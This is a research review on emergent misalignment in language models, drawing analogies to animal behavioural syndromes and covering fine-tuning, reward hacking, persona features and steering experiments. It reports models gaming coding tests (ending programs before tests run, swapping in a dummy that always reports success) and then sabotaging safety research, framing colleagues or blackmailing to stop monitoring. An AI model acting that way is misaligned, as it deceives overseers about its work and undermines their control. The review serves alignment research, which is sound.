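None of the four models lost a detectable amount of general knowledge, so training on insecure code had not simply damaged them. But in Qwen3, fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the score by 11 points, about a third of the drop after insecure code, so part of that model's shift may come from fine-tuning of any kind.

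Fine-tuning on insecure code hardly changes many models' other behavior. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on secure and insecure code, twice each, and then had them complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, but about confronting the person with a gun after training on insecure code. Only two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, did significantly worse after insecure code than after secure code in both runs. Three more did so in one run. In five of the seven affected runs, the model had learned at least 90 percent of the coding task before its other answers became detectably worse, so a model could learn the task without the broad shift.

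Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, by contrast, shifted all 12 models. This is less surprising because many of the test sentences also concerned harm and safety. As Beekman and Jordan warned about animal personality, researchers can find a correlation by measuring one behavior twice. Only seven of the 12 models got worse on a separate test of truthfulness.

### Cheating on coding tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model can pick up bad behavior without seeing examples of it. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, such as by ending a program before the tests can run. In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks where such cheating was possible. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and reasoned about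 harmful goals. When the instructions during training described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned. As with the course version of the insecure code, changing what the behavior implied seems to have limited how much else changed.

Jose and Stastny replicated both results with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and told it about ways to cheat. They then put it in scenarios where it could, for example, frame a human colleague or blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system. The models that had learned to cheat behaved worse overall than those that had not, unless the researchers had approved of cheating in the training instructions. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had less consistent results. All their models learned to cheat in at least some runs, but only some became misaligned,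 and approving of the cheating made no measurable difference.

In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a wide range of coding tasks that rewarded cheating. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and it learned to replace one of the computer's basic programs with a dummy that always reported success. Both models cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks, but training did not make them worse on six misalignment tests from the Anthropic study.

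Both models did become broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on bad examples instead, so they were capable of the shift. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks from reinforcement learning rather than a general disposition. Longer training might have had a broader effect. It may also matter that these models had to discover the cheats themselves, whereas the Anthropic team had taught its models about reward hacking beforehand, which could have led them to associate it with malice. In a comment on the post, a reader mentions several unpublished attempts that also failed to produce broad misalignment through reinforcement learning. If that is right, the published studies make this effect look more common than it is.

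### Warmth and errors

Training for a desirable behavior can also have harmful side effects. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote chatbot replies from 3,667 exchanges with people to be warmer while keeping their content. They fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten exchanges and tested them on general facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent across tasks, and the warm models' rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. When users included a false belief in the question, the increase was 11 points.

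Fine-tuning in general does not explain these errors. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on cold versions of the same replies, and these models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and in some cases fell by as much as 13. The warm models' scores in mathematics and general knowledge barely changed, apart from a fall in the smallest model's knowledge score, so they had not become less able overall. Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

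Correlated shifts can also be beneficial, as genetic correlations can be. In *Some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, a preliminary student project, training a model on good answers about bioethics also improved its answers about environmental policy.

### Links that depend on the data

Researchers can link two behaviors by changing a model's training data. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) invented characters, each with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. For each character, the team trained models on 1,000 documents describing both habits, mixed with ordinary web text. This training had little effect on their behavior. The team then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples of the first habit alone.

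The second habit now appeared in 23 to 93 percent of answers to questions designed to elicit it, depending on the character and the model. It appeared only in models trained on the documents. Fine-tuning on a different habit, such as explaining science like a teacher, produced it in at most 10 percent of answers. The links could also form chains. When one set of documents paired the duck style with discouraging friendships, and another paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky, fine-tuning on the duck style led the model to recommend whisky in 64 percent of answers.

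Existing links between behaviors may be harder to remove than new ones are to create. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model then described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a cheating model that had not been trained on the documents. A different set of documents, which described reward hackers as judging actions by their consequences, created the intended link. Models that were trained on these documents and then learned to cheat reasoned about ethics that way more often.

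The fine-tuning examples also affect which behaviors shift together. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B separately on six sets of bad examples, and all six versions often gave harmful answers. The team then showed each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which was more like itself. The versions trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned AI in at least 96 percent of trials, while those trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice never did. A single mechanism that always controlled both harmful answers and self-description would not produce this pattern.

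### From selection to training

No one seems to have applied the ecologists' debate about constraint and adaptation to language models. *From Aphids to Algorithms* (2025) argues that researchers should study behavioral syndromes in AI systems, and Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow some of the mathematics. They show that the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes under selection, also holds for reinforcement learning. Their population consists of a model's possible answers to each prompt. Let s be an answer's score for some trait, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. If each answer's score stays the same, the average trait changes by

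ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Suppose 40 percent of a model's answers agree with the user, and a training step multiplies the probability of every such answer by 1.1. Agreement rises to 44 percent. The change of 0.04 equals the covariance between whether an answer agrees (1 or 0) and the factor by which the step multiplies its probability.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small model learning multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. The equation closely tracked this change. During training, following suggestions worked better than guessing at random among four options, which is right only a quarter of the time. Like an animal that follows a fairly reliable cue,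 the model had learned a habit that helped on average but failed when conditions changed.

However, that explanation comes from the design of the task, not from the equation. The factor ω measures how a training step changed an answer's probability, whatever the reason. The equation would also hold if agreement had risen because of a shared internal mechanism that brought no benefit.

The response equation, Δz = Gβ, has a counterpart that says more about mechanism. Suppose that two behaviors, z₁ and z₂, depend smoothly on a model's parameters. Let g₁ and g₂ be their gradients, which list how much each behavior changes when each parameter increases slightly. If training pushes only the first behavior, with strength β₁, a small step of the simplest kind changes the parameters in proportion to β₁g₁. The behaviors then change in proportion to

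Δz₁ = (g₁·g₁)β₁

Δz₂ = (g₁·g₂)β₁

In a language model, the products of the gradients take the place of the genetic variances and covariances. If a second behavior depends on the same parameters in a similar way, training the first behavior also shifts the second, even though the second isn't trained directly. This is the counterpart of pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits.

As in biology, the equation covers only one step, and the products change as training continues. Nadaf measured how closely the first step of fine-tuning matched the direction that makes misaligned answers more likely, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The match was slightly closer for insecure code than for the course version, as we would expect. But it was closer still for harmless chat (0.023, compared with 0.019 for insecure code), so the first step poorly predicts which kinds of data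 will cause broad misalignment.

The other terms have rough counterparts too.

| In animals | In language models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The loss or reward used in training | Training adjusts one model, and no population reproduces |
| Pleiotropic gene | Parameters or internal features that affect several behaviors | A training step can adjust all of them slightly at once |
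| Plasticity | Behavior that depends on the prompt | A model usually starts each conversation afresh |
| Correlated response | Correlated shift | The shift does not require inherited differences among individuals |
| Behavioral syndrome | A correlation across many separately trained models | Most studies follow only a few models |

The analogy is weakest for the syndrome itself, because a syndrome is a correlation across individuals, and one model cannot show that any more than one salamander can. The effect of insecure-code training on GPT-4o resembles a correlated response to selection. To find a syndrome, researchers would have to train many models and check whether those that shift most in one behavior also shift most in another. Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code experiments allow a rough check. Of 24 runs, seven got worse on the sentence test, 13 got worse on truthfulness, and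 five got worse on both. We would expect about four to get worse on both by chance, so there is little sign of a syndrome in these data.

Plasticity makes correlated shifts easy to miss. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports experiments that trained GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on mixtures of insecure code and examples of good behavior. The models seemed aligned on ordinary prompts but gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained instructions about coding. They did so more often when the mixture contained more insecure code. A model that seems to have changed narrowly may therefore have changed more broadly in untested contexts.

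The analogy also fails on the question ecologists debate, which is why selection does not remove a harmful behavior. When researchers fine-tune a model only on insecure code, nothing in the training penalizes praise for dictators, because the harm falls on users and does not affect the loss. In the response equation, β₂ is zero, so the shift can last even if no constraint maintains it. The closest equivalent to selection against a spider's attacks on males is training that penalizes the broad change while still rewarding the narrow one. The mixed data in *Conditional misalignment* come close to this. The models partly separated the behaviors, but they did so by distinguishing coding from other subjects, which left some of the misalignment in place.

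### What each account predicts

On the constraint account, two behaviors shift together because they depend on the same internal features or parameters. Training on one should then change the other even when nothing rewards that change. This seems to happen with the warm models' errors, since the warmer replies were supposed to keep their original content. Developers should also find such side effects hard to prevent without weakening the behavior they want. If the tie is fixed, teaching a model the same behavior should have the same side effects regardless of the reasons the examples imply for it. The course version of the insecure code is evidence against a fixed tie between flawed code and broad misalignment, but it does not rule out a tie between deceiving users about code and harming them in other ways.

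On the adaptive account, the link exists because it lowers the loss, or did during pretraining. People who hide flaws in their work are probably more likely to give bad advice, so a model that links the two should predict human writing better than one that treats them as unrelated. If so, correlated shifts should be large when the examples suggest a harmful author and small when the context gives an innocent reason. New documents should also be able to create new links, as they did for Ducky.

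The insecure-code examples contain no questions about dictators, so they cannot directly reward bad answers to such questions. But the broad internal change that produces those answers might also help the model predict insecure code, and training would then favor it. To find out whether training does favor the broad change, researchers need to compare it with a narrow one that fits the same examples.

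The two accounts also overlap when a link was useful in pretraining but is harmful now, like an animal's adaptation that becomes a constraint in a new environment. Under either account, such a link could be hard to break. Jose and Stastny's failure to undo the link between cheating and misalignment fits this possibility, since pretraining presumably created that link and used far more text than their documents contained. But they may have failed because of their method. *Engineering the generalisation landscape of LLMs* describes a different kind of training that can add or remove links between behaviors, and reports that it made models less likely to become broadly misaligned after learning from narrow, harmful examples.

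## Do shared internal features cause these shifts?

According to the constraint account, fine-tuning a model on insecure code also changes its answers about dictators because both behaviors depend on something inside the model that fine-tuning alters. Biologists can test such a claim by changing the suspected shared cause directly, as Wittman and colleagues did when they gave testosterone to female anoles. AI researchers can do this more precisely because they can read and change every number a model computes.

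### Activations, directions and steering

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each piece of text, every layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, and each list contains 5,120 numbers. The parameters stay the same from one conversation to the next, while the activations depend on the text.

We can picture a list of activations as an arrow, and a direction as an arrow of length 1. Suppose a model has only two activations, (2, 1), and the direction (0.6, 0.8) tracks how malicious the speaker is. The activity along that direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs. Adding three times the direction gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises the activity to 5. Projecting the direction out removes the activity along it. In this example, that means subtracting twice the direction, which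 gives (0.8, −0.6) and lowers the activity to 0.

If later layers use activity along this direction both to write code and to answer questions about politics, any training that raises it will change both behaviors, much as a hormone acts on several tissues. Steering tests whether this activity is enough to produce the behaviors, and projecting it out tests whether they depend on it.

### Persona features and persona vectors

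In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) searched for such directions in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few active features out of a possible 2.1 million. Each feature has its own direction. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about topics such as health, law and car maintenance, then picked out the 1,000 features whose activity on 44 test questions had risen most. They steered the original GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

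The strongest feature was a persona feature, a direction that tracks a type of character and affects many behaviors. The team named it "toxic persona" because it is most active on the words of morally questionable characters. Steering the original model toward it produced malicious answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it made their answers less malicious. The feature was already more active when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the model's answers did not yet count as misaligned.

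In an Anthropic project the same year, Runjin Chen and colleagues used a simpler method to find what they called persona vectors (recounted in Drake and Eberstadt, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, 2026). They subtracted a model's average activations without a trait from its average activations with it. For example, if the averages are (3, 5) in malicious answers and (0, 1) in ordinary ones, the vector is (3, 4), which points in the same direction as (0.6, 0.8).

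Chen and colleagues could stop a model from acquiring a trait by steering it toward that trait during fine-tuning. The steering supplies extra activity along the trait's direction, so fine-tuning doesn't have to change the parameters as much to produce it, and the extra activity disappears when the steering stops. Drake and Eberstadt instead steered a Qwen2.5 model away from its persona direction while fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24 to about 50 percent. Steering along random directions did not raise the rate. Training probably compensated for the missing activity, leaving the model with too much once the steering stopped. Both results suggest that training on bad advice tends to increase activity along this direction.

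Similar features exist in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They selected 126 features that fine-tuning had changed and whose descriptions seemed relevant. Steering with 25 of them produced misalignment. One feature made Gemma 3 give misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning. Features drawn at random from those that had changed most almost never produced misalignment.

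Steering shows what a feature can do, but fine-tuning may not work through that feature to the same extent. *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out that steering takes a model outside its normal range of activations. A similar concern applies to the testosterone implants in tree swallows. Removing a single feature can instead understate its role, because behavior may change little if other features also carry it.

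There is good evidence that several features are involved. In GPT-4o, steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. Each set of bad examples produced its own mix of misbehavior, and none matched the effect of a single feature. Vetter and colleagues found that the features best at causing misalignment were not always good at suppressing it.

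Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) reports that one of these is especially active at the start of the assistant's replies. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1 percent in all the misaligned models. But for many of the weakened features, steering the original model away from them caused little misalignment. Good and bad behavior therefore do not seem to be opposite ends of a single internal scale. If several features link the behaviors, training could shift those features in different combinations, and the constraint would be looser than if a single feature linked them all.

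### Removing and adding a persona subspace

The OpenAI team chose its features by examining models that were already misaligned. Nadaf instead chose directions before any fine-tuning, in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model answered questions about medicine, finance, sports and code under neutral instructions. Nadaf then ran each answer back through the model twice, once with the writer described as dangerously reckless and once as carefully cautious. The words of the answer were identical, so the difference in activations reflected the description.

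Nadaf summarized these differences with four directions for each subject. These directions define a subspace, and projecting it out removes the activity along all of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces. The model therefore already represented reckless writers in partly the same way across subjects. About 82 percent of the shared part lay outside a similar subspace for writing style, so style alone doesn't explain the overlap.

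Nadaf then intervened on the subspace in four ways, mostly using versions of the model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, graded the answers to questions on other subjects. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

| Intervention on the subspace | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with no removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
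| Removed from activations after fine-tuning | 17.7% | 27.9% with no removal, 28.2% with a random subspace removed |
| Added to activations of the original model | Up to 45.4% | 0% with a random direction at the same strengths |
| Removed from parameter changes during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with no removal |

Nadaf first tested whether broad misalignment needs the subspace to form, by projecting the subspace out at three layers throughout fine-tuning and then stopping before testing the model. The model gave no misaligned answers even though it could use the subspace again, so fine-tuning had not taught it the broad behavior. The result also held with training on dangerous sports advice, and almost no misalignment appeared after two passes through the financial data. The comparison with a random subspace shows that removing just any few directions is not enough to prevent misalignment.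 But the random subspace probably carried much less activity than the persona subspace, so removing it disturbed the model less.

The removal also stopped the model from learning to give the reckless financial advice in its training examples. The fine-tuned model answered about 90 percent of financial questions recklessly without the removal and none with it. We would expect this if reckless financial advice and broad misalignment depend on the same features. But Nadaf measured both behaviors with the same alignment score, so anything that improved the model's answers in general would have reduced both. The removal might also have left the model unable to represent any bad character. The experiment is like blocking a hormone and finding that neither of two behaviors develops. Both may need the hormone, but the result doesn't tell us whether an animal could develop one without the other by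 another route.

To test whether the subspace is enough to cause misalignment without fine-tuning, Nadaf added its main direction to the original model's activations. At a strength of 20 percent of the activations' typical length, 5.6 percent of answers were misaligned. This rose to 19.8 percent of answers at a strength of 25 percent and 45.4 percent at a strength of 30 percent. At least 98 percent of answers were still coherent at these strengths, but fewer than one in 20 were coherent at a strength of 50 percent. The direction can produce misalignment, but the highest rate exceeds that of the fine-tuned model, so the experiment does not show how much of the misalignment from fine-tuning comes from this direction.

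Projecting out the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, with a 95 percent interval from 17 to 52 percent. Either the trained model also produces bad answers in other ways, or projection is less effective at that stage. The subspace therefore seems more important for learning the disposition than for expressing it later.

In the fourth intervention, Nadaf removed the part of each training step's parameter change that would write directly into the subspace, but the model still became misaligned. This is compatible with the first result because the model's existing parameters can still write into the subspace, and training can change the signals that reach them. Suppose an existing parameter adds 0.5 units of activity for each unit of an earlier signal. If training raises that signal from 2 to 8, the activity rises from 1 to 4 although the parameter has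 not changed. Similarly, many genes can affect the level of one hormone, so preventing changes in a few of them may not keep the level constant.

The two kinds of removal are not perfectly comparable, because the runs with restricted parameter changes trained fewer parts of the model. Comparing each result with its own control is more reliable. Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the subspace out of the parameters after fine-tuning, and none selectively removed the misalignment. All three relied on the same rough estimate of where the parameters write into the subspace, so a better edit might succeed.

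Other evidence suggests that different kinds of bad advice act on the same structure. Three models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice shifted in nearly the same direction (similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes). Training on bad financial advice also raised the probability of misaligned answers to medical questions.

If different subjects reinforce one another through a shared structure, spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects should increase the effect. Nadaf tested this with about 230,000 tokens (pieces of text). The main measure was the log-probability that the model gave to a fixed set of misaligned answers. Training on all four subjects together raised it by 128.2. Adding up the parameter changes from four separate models, each trained on one subject's share of the data, raised it by 115.6.

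The extra 12.6 units are weak evidence of reinforcement. A similar mixture of harmless data raised the measure by 115.2, so most of the rise occurs with fine-tuning of any kind. When Nadaf subtracted the log-probability of aligned answers, the mixture did 9.2 units worse than the combined models. Graded answers were also inconclusive. The four-subject model gave misaligned answers 26.9 percent of the time, compared with an average of 15.4 percent for models trained on one subject, but the difference was not statistically significant. A model trained on only code and finance gave misaligned answers 41.0 percent of the time.

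All these experiments used one fairly small model. Drake and Eberstadt also removed and added a persona direction in other Qwen2.5 models. Removing it from one misaligned model cut its misaligned answers from 21 to 10 percent. Adding it had a much weaker effect than in Nadaf's experiment. When they added one model's direction to another model that shared only its pretraining, 2.8 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1 percent for random directions.

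### One persona or several?

Weckauff and colleagues found that fine-tuned models often behave inconsistently across tasks. This suggests that fine-tuning does not always turn the assistant into a single malicious character, which would presumably behave consistently. The researchers asked models to choose between descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI. They also showed each model one of its own answers next to an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The alternative was harmless when the real answer was harmful, and harmful when the real answer was harmless.

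The version trained on risky financial advice picked its own answer 99 percent of the time when that answer was very harmful, compared with 14 percent for the version trained on insecure code. The insecure-code version picked its own answer 97 percent of the time when that answer was harmless, yet it gave at least one harmful answer to 65 percent of the questions when asked each one ten times. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split between the two groups of datasets, but less sharply.

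Weckauff and colleagues also compared the models' activations. In each model, the direction separating harmful from harmless answers was nearly at right angles to the direction separating misaligned from aligned self-descriptions. Fine-tuning could therefore change harmful behavior without a matching change in self-description. But the two directions were also nearly at right angles in the versions where both behaviors changed together, so the angle does not explain why the datasets had different effects. The team did not steer the models along these directions, and the activations came from two different tasks, which could itself make the directions differ.

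The harm directions were more alike across models, with similarities of 0.65 to 0.81 among the versions trained on medical, financial and sports advice. The medical version's direction was also similar to those of the legal and security versions (0.70 to 0.72), although those two described themselves as aligned. These results fit a shared feature for harmful answers better than a complete character that also controls how the model describes itself.

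Costa and Vicente propose that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct, which they call persona-model collapse. They asked models to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide specializing in Himalayan plants, and to answer 30 questions about moral values ten times as each character, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19 percent of its answers before fine-tuning, 48 percent after training on secure code and 73 percent after training on insecure code. Across four models, a measure of how consistently a character repeated its answers fell by an average of 75 percent after training on insecure code and 60 percent after training on secure code.

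Much of the loss of consistency therefore comes from fine-tuning in general. But fine-tuning on insecure code had a larger effect in every model, and GPT-4o could still follow simple instructions perfectly. Most of the models trained on insecure code also still rated care and fairness highly when they were not playing a character, whereas the original models gave both low ratings when they played toxic characters.

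Costa and Vicente looked for collapse inside a model by giving Qwen3-235B descriptions of 1,000 characters and measuring how many directions its activations effectively varied along. Their measure is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances. Four directions with a variance of 1 each give 4²/4 = 4. If one direction has a variance of 7 and the other three have 1 each, the result is 10²/52, or about 1.9. Shifting every character toward malice by the same amount would not change this number.

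In the last layer, the number was 10.5 percent lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, and about 3.5 percent lower after training on secure code. Averaged over all layers, the two fine-tuned versions differed by only half a percentage point. Both had also become much less coherent in ordinary conversation, with scores falling from 99 to about 50 out of 100. The internal evidence for collapse is therefore modest. No one has yet tested whether preserving the differences between characters would prevent misalignment, so collapse could be a side effect rather than a cause.

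*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) challenges the idea of a shared cause more directly. It reports that no general misalignment direction transfers across misaligned models. A fine-tuned model tends to give more harmful answers to questions that the original model represents as closer to the fine-tuning examples. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets. Costa and Vicente note that instructing a model to act evil produces a different pattern, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning simply switches on an evil character.

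This result conflicts with Nadaf's finding that three models shifted in nearly the same direction. All three had been trained on harmful advice, so they may have had more in common than a wider selection of models would. Shared features and distance from the training data could also both matter, if questions closer to that data activate the shared features more strongly.

The training method also affects whether a model uses the shared direction. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in two ways. When they trained only a small set of added parameters, 3.4 percent of answers were misaligned, and the activations moved slightly toward the persona direction. When they trained all the parameters on the same data, only 0.3 percent were misaligned, and the activations moved slightly away from it. The rates are low, but they suggest that training on insecure code does not always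 use the shared direction, even when the model contains it.

The steering and removal experiments are good evidence that shared features help cause correlated shifts, as the constraint account requires. But a shared cause also fits the adaptive account. A hormone, for example, can link two behaviors because selection favored the combination. The experiments do not show why these features link so many behaviors.

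They also leave open whether training can break the link. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the broad misalignment from a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code by retraining it on little more than a hundred examples of secure code. But this may have reduced insecure coding and broad misalignment together, much as breeding from shy zebrafish would make a bold line shy again without separating boldness from speed of feeding. Retraining on good health advice reduced the broad misalignment almost as much, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The two behaviors may therefore be at least partly separable.

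## Does training favor the broad change over the narrow one?

Training can change many behaviors at once through a shared internal feature, but it doesn't have to. A model could learn to give bad medical advice and stay the same on every other subject. The adaptive account therefore needs an explanation for why the broad change is so common. Either fine-tuning itself favors the broad change, or pretraining favored a link between the behaviors.

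### Easier or rewarded

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of change in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice produced the broad change. To get the narrow one, they added a loss penalty that grew as the model's answers on other subjects diverged from the original model's. The resulting model gave bad advice on the training subject and stayed aligned elsewhere, so a narrow solution exists.

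For a parameter change of a given size, the broad solution fitted the training examples better than the narrow one. It was also more stable, meaning that random disturbances to the change raised the loss less.

Training can favor a broad change even when no example rewards its breadth. Suppose that a model's tendency to give bad medical advice equals 3b + n, where b is a setting that affects its answers on every subject and n is a setting that affects only medicine. Both start at 0, and the training examples, which are all medical, require a tendency of 6. Ordinary training adjusts each setting in proportion to its effect on this tendency, so b grows three times as fast as n, and training ends at b = 1.8 and n = 0.6. Nine-tenths of the new tendency then comes from the broad setting, although b = 2 alone or n = 6 alone would have fit the examples equally well.

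Animal populations also change most readily in the directions with the most genetic variation, even if one of the traits that change is not under selection. A broad solution that is merely easier for training to reach corresponds to this bias, which the G matrix describes, so it supports the constraint account more than the adaptive one. Fine-tuning would reward the broad change only if that change lowered the loss more than any narrow change could, however long training lasted.

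In practice the distinction is less clear, because developers stop training after a limited number of steps and often penalize large parameter changes. If the total change in the example could not exceed 2, changing only the broad setting would still produce a tendency of 6, while changing only the narrow one would produce a tendency of just 2. Training under such a limit favors the broad solution because of how the model's parameters are arranged, not because bad answers about politics improve its predictions about medicine.

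Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrow solutions without a penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with five schedules for the size of the training steps, and searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better-aligned answers on other subjects than the other. The differences they found were small and shrank as they sampled more answers. The search was weak because every run minimized the same loss, but the result suggests that ordinary training on this data reliably leads to a broad solution.

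Other data and models give different results. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, most models learned to write insecure code without a consistent broad shift. Blocking the broad change also does not guarantee that a model will learn the narrow one. Nadaf's model learned neither behavior when the persona subspace was missing during fine-tuning.

### What pretraining could have rewarded

The pretraining explanation starts from the fact that people's traits are correlated. Suppose that 5 percent of the people who post code online are malicious. They hide a flaw in 60 percent of their programs, while other people leave a flaw in 6 percent of theirs. Half of malicious people's advice is harmful, compared with 2 percent of everyone else's. These invented numbers illustrate what a model could gain by linking the two behaviors.

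Overall, 4.4 percent of the advice is harmful. Once a writer has posted a flawed program, the chance that the writer is malicious rises from 5 to 34 percent, and the chance that their next piece of advice is harmful rises to about 19 percent. After three flawed programs, the chance of harmful advice is about 49 percent. A model that adjusts its predictions in this way will have a lower loss than one that always predicts 4.4 percent, so pretraining should teach the model to link flawed programs with harmful advice. If the writer explains that the program is for a security course, malicious and ordinary people are about equally likely to include a flaw, so the flaw is no evidence of malice and the prediction should stay at 4.4 percent.

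Fine-tuning on 6,000 flawed programs would then be overwhelming evidence about what kind of writer the assistant is. This explains why presenting the same code as course material usually prevents the broad shift. Unlike the first version of the adaptive account, this version does not require fine-tuning to reward broad change, because the reward came earlier in training.

Vetter and colleagues searched web text for the origin of the link. Developers had not published the models' pretraining data, so the team took one million web documents from an open collection, spread equally over 24 topics. They then ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each of 23 features that had caused misalignment in the steering experiments.

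The top documents for some features described villains, manipulation and domination. They included fan pages about fictional characters, first-person accounts of abuse and reports by vigilantes who presented harm as self-defense. Sarcasm features responded to mocking texts on almost any topic, and other features responded to texts about getting around restrictions.

If such texts taught the model to link these behaviors, fine-tuning on them might bring out the misalignment. The team selected 1,000 documents for each of three features, generated a matching question for each document, and removed web clutter while keeping the human author's content and tone. Fine-tuning on these pairs did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6 percent, in a model that also answered incoherently about a third of the time.

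The team then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers, using each document only as a source of ideas. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 on these pairs made up to 10.4 percent of its answers misaligned, with fewer than 10 percent incoherent. Pairs based on Gemma 3's documents also made Gemma 2 misaligned in up to 10.8 percent of answers.

Part of this effect comes from the way the synthetic pairs were made. Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 4.0 percent of the time after training on pairs based on randomly chosen documents, compared with 10.4 percent for the selected documents under the same training settings. Across models and settings, the odds of a misaligned answer were about 2.3 times as high with the selected documents, so their content also contributes.

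Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether broad misalignment depended on the question-and-answer format or on the phrasing of a language model. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written answers from a chemistry question-and-answer site, using either the highest-rated or the lowest-rated answer to each question. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the lowest-rated answers caused more. Human writing can therefore produce the effect if it already consists of answers to questions. Since the highest-rated answers also caused some misalignment, the effect cannot come entirely from models inferring that the author is bad.

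Format matters in other experiments too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports that changing the format of training examples without changing their content, for instance by rewriting medical advice as computer code, cut the resulting misalignment by about half on average. If the model simply inferred the author's character from the content, format would matter less. One explanation, which Vetter and colleagues also suggest, is that the model learns the character in pretraining and fine-tuning attaches it to the assistant. Text that doesn't look like an assistant's reply would then attach it less effectively.

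The document study supports the claim that these features respond to recognizable kinds of human writing. It does not show that such writing created them, or that linking the behaviors lowered the loss in pretraining. A feature for villainy would activate on stories about villains whether or not such stories created it. Testing the explanation directly would require pretraining models with and without the relevant texts, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford.

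Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, ran a similar experiment on a small model, which they pretrained from scratch on an artificial language where every task has two valid kinds of answer. They labeled one kind "aligned" and the other "misaligned", trained the model to give aligned answers everywhere, and then trained it to give misaligned answers to one task on one subject. The change spread more widely when more of the pretraining data was misaligned, at least for a hard task. So pretraining can affect how far a later change spreads, but the labels are arbitrary, and the model could not learn anything about malicious people. A closer test would keep the number of misaligned answers constant and vary how often they come from the same author.

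The team's experiments with ordinary language are harder to explain as a simple inference about character. The team fine-tuned models on bad answers from each of 12 combinations of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). Misalignment spread easily from one subject to another but less easily from one task to another. A model that had learned to be a harmful tutor in medicine was often a harmful tutor in finance too, while its summaries were less affected. The effect was usually strongest on the task used in training, and the fact that some tasks leave less room for harm doesn't fully explain this. The link seems to depend partly on the task, as well as on the character the model appears to have.

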